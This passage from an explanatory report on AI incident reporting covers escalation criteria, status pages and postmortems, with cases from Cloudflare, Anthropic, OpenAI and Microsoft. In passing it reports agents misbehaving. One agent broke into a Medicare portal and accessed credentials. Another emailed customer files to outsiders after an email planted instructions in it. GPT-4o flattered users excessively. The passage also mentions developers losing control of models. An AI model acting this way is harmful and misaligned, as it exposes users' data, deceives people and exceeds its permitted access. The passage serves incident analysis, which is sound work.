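| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

The anonymous message about the refund agent would start as F6 and become F1 once the payment records confirmed it, although the shop would still know nothing about the sender. A good source can also be wrong. Services Australia could reasonably have rated OpenAI a B for information about its own agents, but the company's assurance that its agent had not accessed credentials turned out to be false. It is better to rate each claim in a message separately. Since "probably true" can mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another, the receiver should add a percentage if a decision depends on the rating.

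### When to involve other countries

Some incidents are too large or too widespread for one country to handle. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which ones, with three possible outcomes. Officials *escalate* an incident that needs international coordination, send an *alert* if other countries need information or support, and *discard* the rest. In simplified form, they would:

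1. Discard the incident if AI was not a cause or if existing rules exclude the subject, as they may for military use.
2. Escalate immediately if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody stole a model's weights, or if the developer lost control of a model.
3. Otherwise, group the incident with earlier ones that have the same root cause, and judge the severity of the whole group.
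4. Escalate if the severity is at least four out of five and the harm is spreading across borders.
5. Consider whether permanent damage in one country would affect others.
6. Send an alert if a near miss reveals a weakness that other countries may share.

The second step does not require any harm to have occurred. It is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify early escalation when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. For example, a developer may know that a model gave weapons advice but not what the user did with it.

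Unlike most AI laws, DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, uses numbers to help define a major incident. Its measures include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and effects in at least two EU countries. A bank can check these figures on the first day. An AI developer would find it much harder to decide whether a chatbot had done "serious harm to a person's health".

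The researchers tried their criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was an alleged ricin plot in India, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding such a case may be right in a finished investigation, but it is risky for a first report, when hardly anything is confirmed. A "pending" outcome with a review date would suit such cases better.

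### The argument over false alarms

The decision rule supports a low threshold for acting. If an international response costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 1,000 units, it is worth starting whenever the probability that the incident is real exceeds 0.1%, even though nearly every alarm close to that threshold would be false.

But this calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on later responses. If officials become so used to false alarms that they ignore half of all alarms, each alarm averts half as much harm on average, and the threshold doubles. Much also depends on what counts as losing control. OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal would probably qualify. If Anthropic's false police tip also qualified, governments could receive an urgent international notice about a message that a spam filter had already caught. The "alert" outcome helps because it lets officials share information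 with little effort and without asking anyone to mobilise.

Deciding whether to escalate is harder when the harm is continuous. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Officials would miss a serious risk if they never escalated such harm, but if they always did, the alert would be permanent and they would learn nothing from it.

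Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and report any abnormal rise. This would reduce repeated alarms, but a steady 500,000 people affected each week could become the accepted baseline, so regulators would also need to set an upper limit. Reliable baselines would take time to establish, since most of the data belongs to a few companies that define harm differently.

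The ten test cases can't settle this argument because all were notable incidents, and the researchers were looking for harms that existing rules miss. Officials could estimate the number of false alarms by applying the criteria to a month of ordinary reports, including the hoaxes and duplicates, and counting how many they would have sent abroad.

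## Status updates, corrections and postmortems

The business that cut off its agent's email access now has customers asking why nobody is replying, whether strangers have their files, and how long this will last. It can answer the first question but may not be able to answer the other two. Companies that run online services face similar questions whenever something breaks, and they usually post short updates during the failure and publish a postmortem afterwards.

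### Status pages

A *status page* is a web page where a company posts timestamped entries about a current failure. Many companies use four labels for these entries. "Investigating" means that engineers know something is wrong, "identified" that they think they know the cause, "monitoring" that they have applied a fix and are watching it, and "resolved" that they consider the incident over. Old entries stay on the page, so anyone can later check what the company said at a given time.

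Here is a possible entry for the customer files case:

```
10 November, 10:00 UTC    Investigating
Impact:       our support agent emailed customer files to outside
              addresses; number of customers unknown
Cause:        unknown
Remedy:       agent's email access off since 09:25 UTC
Next update:  by 11:00 UTC, even if we have nothing new
```

Impact, cause and remedy have separate lines because the business will learn them at different times. If it had written "a bug in our email tool exposed customer files" and then discovered that an attacker had planted instructions in an email, it would have to withdraw the whole sentence, and some customers might conclude that their files were safe after all. If the business promises a time for the next update, customers don't have to check constantly, and staff have to write something even when they have no news.

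### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 its network failed, which disrupted ChatGPT, X and many other services. Cloudflare changed its explanation several times before publishing a detailed postmortem the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

| Time (UTC) | Audience | Suspected or stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
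| 11:32 to 13:05 | Engineers | Trouble in a storage service called Workers KV, and possibly a very large attack |
| Before 15:30 | Press | A "spike in unusual traffic" of unknown origin |
| 15:30 | Press | A configuration file that had grown too large |
| That evening | Public | A change to database permissions, which had made the file too large |

Cloudflare scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The scoring model uses a list of traits stored in a file, which a database query rebuilds every five minutes. At 11:05, engineers changed the database's access permissions, and the query began returning duplicate entries. These pushed the file over its limit of 200 traits, which crashed the software that read it.

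Cloudflare's engineers had reasonable grounds to suspect an attack. The permissions change reached the database gradually, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. An internal error rarely causes that pattern. Then the status page went down too, although Cloudflare hosts it entirely outside its own systems. This was a coincidence, but some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both the network and the page.

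Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare outage disrupts public web services* quotes both statements to the press. In the first, a spokesperson said the company didn't know what had caused the traffic spike but still blamed the spike for the errors. The postmortem lists elevated traffic to Workers KV only among the early symptoms. A statement such as "We are seeing errors and unusual traffic, and don't yet know how they are related" would have needed no correction.

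Some labels on the status page were also premature. Cloudflare (2025) posted the first entry at 11:48, 20 minutes after customers' traffic began to fail, and marked the problem "identified" at 13:09. According to the postmortem, engineers were not confident of the trigger until 13:37. The 13:09 entry may have referred to the Workers KV problem, which they had just worked around. At 14:42 the company wrote that it believed the incident was resolved, two minutes after a second wave of login failures began.

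These records support several different lengths for the outage. It lasted about three hours if it ended when most traffic recovered at 14:30, and more than five and a half hours if it ended when every service was back at 17:06. The first and last entries on the status page are 7 hours 40 minutes apart. The start time is also uncertain. The postmortem gives 11:20 in its first sentence and 11:28 in its timeline, while ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, put it at about 11:30.

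### What belongs in a postmortem

| Part | Question it should answer | Cloudflare's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline | What happened when, and on whose clock? | Entries from 11:05 to 17:06, all in UTC |
| Impact | Who lost what? | A description for each of six services |
| Contributing causes | What had to be true for this to happen? | The permissions change, a query that relied on the old permissions, and a limit that crashed the software |
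| Detection | Who or what noticed, and how soon? | An automatic test at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors |
| Actions | What will change, who will do it, and by when? | Four planned improvements, with no owners or dates |

Most failures happen only when several causes combine. Cloudflare's permissions change was part of a security improvement, and it would have been harmless if the query had specified which database to use. The crash would also have been much smaller if Cloudflare had tried the new file on a few machines before sending it to all of them. A company that only reverses the last change leaves the other weaknesses in place.

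Even a good account can leave gaps. Cloudflare says the file normally held about 60 traits and doubled in size, which would bring it to about 120, well below the limit of 200. Elsewhere it says the number of rows "more than" doubled, which could explain the crash, but it doesn't give the final count.

Customers can't easily follow up on planned improvements that have no dates. The improvements Cloudflare planned in November included treating its own configuration files as cautiously as files from users. On 5 December it had another outage, of about 25 minutes, after engineers changed its configuration to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. Because the planned work had no date, customers couldn't tell whether it was late or not yet due.

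Cloudflare's postmortem doesn't name any engineers. Punishing the engineer who made the permissions change would make people less frank and achieve little, since another engineer could have made the same change a week later. A *blameless* postmortem can still criticise the organisation harshly, and it doesn't have to excuse sabotage.

People explaining AI incidents can easily make a similar mistake by blaming the model and stopping there. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach finds such explanations weak because an agent can do only what its tools, passwords and network connections allow. Learning that the agent had a password it didn't need gives an engineer something to fix, while learning that it "went rogue" does not.

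### Anthropic's three bugs

A model can answer every request on time while its answers get worse. No alarm goes off, and the only sign may be complaints.

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the initial share at 0.8%. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Updates on 25 and 26 August had already introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in software that translates code for Google's AI chips, sometimes made a model skip the most likely next word.

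Errors in a small percentage of requests can affect many users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being sent to the wrong servers, someone who sent 100 would have a 55% chance of having at least one misrouted. In fact, users who were misrouted once tended to be misrouted again, so the errors affected fewer people but affected each of them more. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Impact statements should therefore count both requests and users.

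Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in question. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

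Anthropic was slow to acknowledge the incident but then kept to its schedule. The first entry in its status report, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 00:15 UTC on 9 September, 35 days after the first bug appeared. In that entry, Anthropic promised an update by the end of the week. It posted the update on Friday 12 September, promising a postmortem the following week, and published the postmortem on 17 September.

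| Point | First notice, 9 September | Postmortem, 17 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of bugs | Two | Three |
| Start of the investigation | An incident opened "last week" | Late August |
| Routing fix | Rolled out | Begun on 4 September, finished on Anthropic's own platforms by the 16th, still under way on Amazon's |
| Models with the word-skipping bug | Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5 for certain, Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 possibly |

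The notice apparently didn't mention the stray-character bug, which engineers had found and removed a week earlier, so a customer who had seen Thai in the middle of an English answer would have found nothing about it there.

Anthropic said it would use evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and run them continuously on the live service. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

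### OpenAI's two accounts of a flattering model

OpenAI's tests failed to catch sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automatic evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the evaluation and user results more weight than the expert testers' concerns.

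The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on the 25th. User feedback came in over the weekend, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on X that day. Late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A complaint from that Monday could therefore be about either the old model or the new model with the changed prompt, depending on the hour and the user.

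OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which a post on the company's forum dates to 29 April, attributed the problem mainly to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May described several changes, including the use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful on its own, but together they may have weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and it was more detailed but less certain than the first explanation.

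The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the first account as "relatively thin". In a blog post, Willison (2025) compared the second to "a good outage postmortem".

In its May account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and announce even small updates. Announcing small updates would help anyone who reports a flaw. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who noticed a change had no published date to compare it with.

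People noticed problems that the tests had missed at both companies, but OpenAI needed three days and Anthropic about a month. A likely reason is that OpenAI had given everyone the same change, while Anthropic's bugs left most users with normal answers and produced contradictory complaints. A developer can make such complaints more useful by recording the time, model version and platform for each one and comparing these details with a list of its updates.

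### Corrections and silent edits

OpenAI told Services Australia in an email that its agent had accessed no credentials, and corrected the claim 18 days later. Because nobody can edit an email after sending it, the agency can still prove what it had been told. If OpenAI had made the claim on a web page and quietly changed it, the agency might have looked careless for not replacing its passwords sooner.

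A correction is part of a report's provenance. Dubach describes how Hugging Face revised its account of the July intrusion. It first reported limited access to internal data, then published a full reconstruction on 27 July, and later corrected how long the attack had lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. On 30 July, Hugging Face also clarified that the maintainers of the ExploitGym test had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. The maintainers had an obvious interest in people being able to find and cite that correction.

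Dubach argues that changes like these don't count against a company unless it makes them silently, and proposes labelling each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. The first three labels work well together, but "corrected" is better as an additional mark, because a corrected claim may still be only an assessment.

News stories change too, and readers usually can't see how. The 19 November version of the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) shows that it was published at 7:52 am and updated at 10:17 am, but not which words changed. That version dated a Microsoft outage to "late last week". By 25 November, the story (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gave the date as 11 November instead, which seems to be wrong. The outage started at 16:20 UTC on the 12th, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*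 (2026). A separate problem with Microsoft Teams had begun about 15 hours earlier, on the evening of the 11th in New York, and the reporters may have used that date.

Microsoft's own explanation also changed. Its preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), attributed a loss of nearly 14% of server capacity to "an unrelated issue from the previous day". Microsoft's final report (2026), dated 20 November, attributed reduced capacity to planned maintenance. If both reports refer to the same servers, customers would want to know, because a company can choose when to do maintenance. The final report replaced the preliminary one, so anyone comparing them needs a saved copy of the earlier version or a journalist's quotations from it.

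A company can avoid most of this with a short note at the top of the page:

```
Version 3, 12 November, 16:00 UTC
Corrected:  214 customers affected; version 2 gave 180
Reason:     we found a second outside address in the mail log
Earlier versions: 1 (10 November), 2 (11 November)
```

The company should also write directly to the 34 customers it has just added, who may have read version 2 and stopped worrying. If an old version contains personal data or information that could help attackers, the company can replace that passage with a dated note.

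### Blaming AI for the outages of November 2026

Microsoft's outage was one of several that month, and many people suspected a common cause.

| System | Date | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 | 12 to 13 November | A dormant defect from a July update, which heavy load set off |
| US air traffic control | 13 November | A flood of data that disrupted old equipment; root cause still under investigation on 17 November |
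| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| A classified NSA network | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance; the director of national intelligence blamed patches for October's PHP flaws |

On the evening of 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed AI was behind the failures. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Mullin's source was a technology contact he wouldn't name. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98% sure the failures were not a cyberattack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

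The claim became stronger as reporters repeated it. According to the headline on Lichtenberg's article, the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts were "under attack from rogue AI", but according to the title in the browser tab, Mullin had only floated the idea. Edwards (2026), in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, kept closer to the interview, writing that Mullin had "suggested" AI could be the cause and marking the story as developing.

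"AI caused the outages" could mean that attackers used AI, that a company's own AI agents or AI-written code failed, or that engineers broke something while patching flaws that AI had found. Only the patching explanation has official support, and only for the NSA. Microsoft said its outage did not come from AI or agents. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a newspaper report in which experts blamed most of the failures on such patches. The operators' public explanations don't support so broad a claim, though Microsoft hadn't said what its July fix was for.

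Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. This does not prove that no link exists, especially since the air traffic investigation was still open. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid or that anyone had fully investigated. He may be right, but he offered no evidence.

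Mathis also quotes a description of the cluster as a "lumpy coincidence". Random events do bunch together more than people expect. Suppose that large outages happen independently, once a week on average (an invented rate):

```
chance of 5 or more in a given week        ≈ 0.37%
chance of at least one such week in a year
                1 − (1 − 0.0037)^52        ≈ 17%
```

Even with no common cause, a week like that would happen about once every five years. Reporters also look harder for outages after the first few, so smaller failures get into the news. A shared cause is still possible, but the cluster alone is weak evidence of one.

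An early report could have put it this way:

> As of 17 November, the operators have given separate explanations and report no sign of an attack. The cause of the air traffic failure is still under investigation. The Homeland Security secretary says he believes AI was involved, citing a contact he has not named.

This wording attributes each claim and dates the whole statement, so later findings can add to it without making it false. It covers only the outages, so it would still have been accurate after the news on 24 November that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. That news might have contradicted a broader statement such as "There were no cyberattacks."

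### Lawsuits, attackers and candour

A company that publishes a candid postmortem takes the legal risk that Hoefer describes. Anthropic wrote that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", and a lawyer for an unhappy customer could quote that in court. Attackers can also learn from an account of what broke. Cloudflare published the faulty database query and the code that crashed. Publishing them was fairly safe once Cloudflare had replaced the bad file, but would have been reckless while the file was still spreading.

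Microsoft's final report opens with a page of legal disclaimers, including one that the company makes no warranties about the information in it. Microsoft also published its reports in an area that only customers' administrators can open. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an executive posted a shorter version on X a day after the preliminary report. Information Age obtained the preliminary report anyway, and 365Fanatic offers the final one as a download. Restricting access therefore gave Microsoft little protection and left ordinary users dependent on other people's copies.

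The law can protect the report instead. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so its investigators can write plainly about what went wrong. Injured passengers can still sue, but they have to use other evidence. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. GovAI's proposed trial program would give AI companies similar protection. That protection should cover a company's analysis of its failure but leave the underlying logs available to courts. Otherwise, a developer could hide evidence by attaching it to a postmortem.

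Redaction is better at keeping useful details from attackers than at reducing legal risk. In the customer files case, the business could leave out the outside addresses and the exact message that triggered the agent's actions, and still publish the times, the number of customers and the causes. It should mark each redaction and give the reason, because an unmarked one misleads readers in the same way as a silent edit.

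Addressing doubts like Marcus's requires an independent reviewer who can read what the company cut and say whether it matters. METR and Redwood had this role in OpenAI's case. Invited reviewers may see only what the company gives them, so their agreement with the company should let them request specific records and report any refusal publicly.
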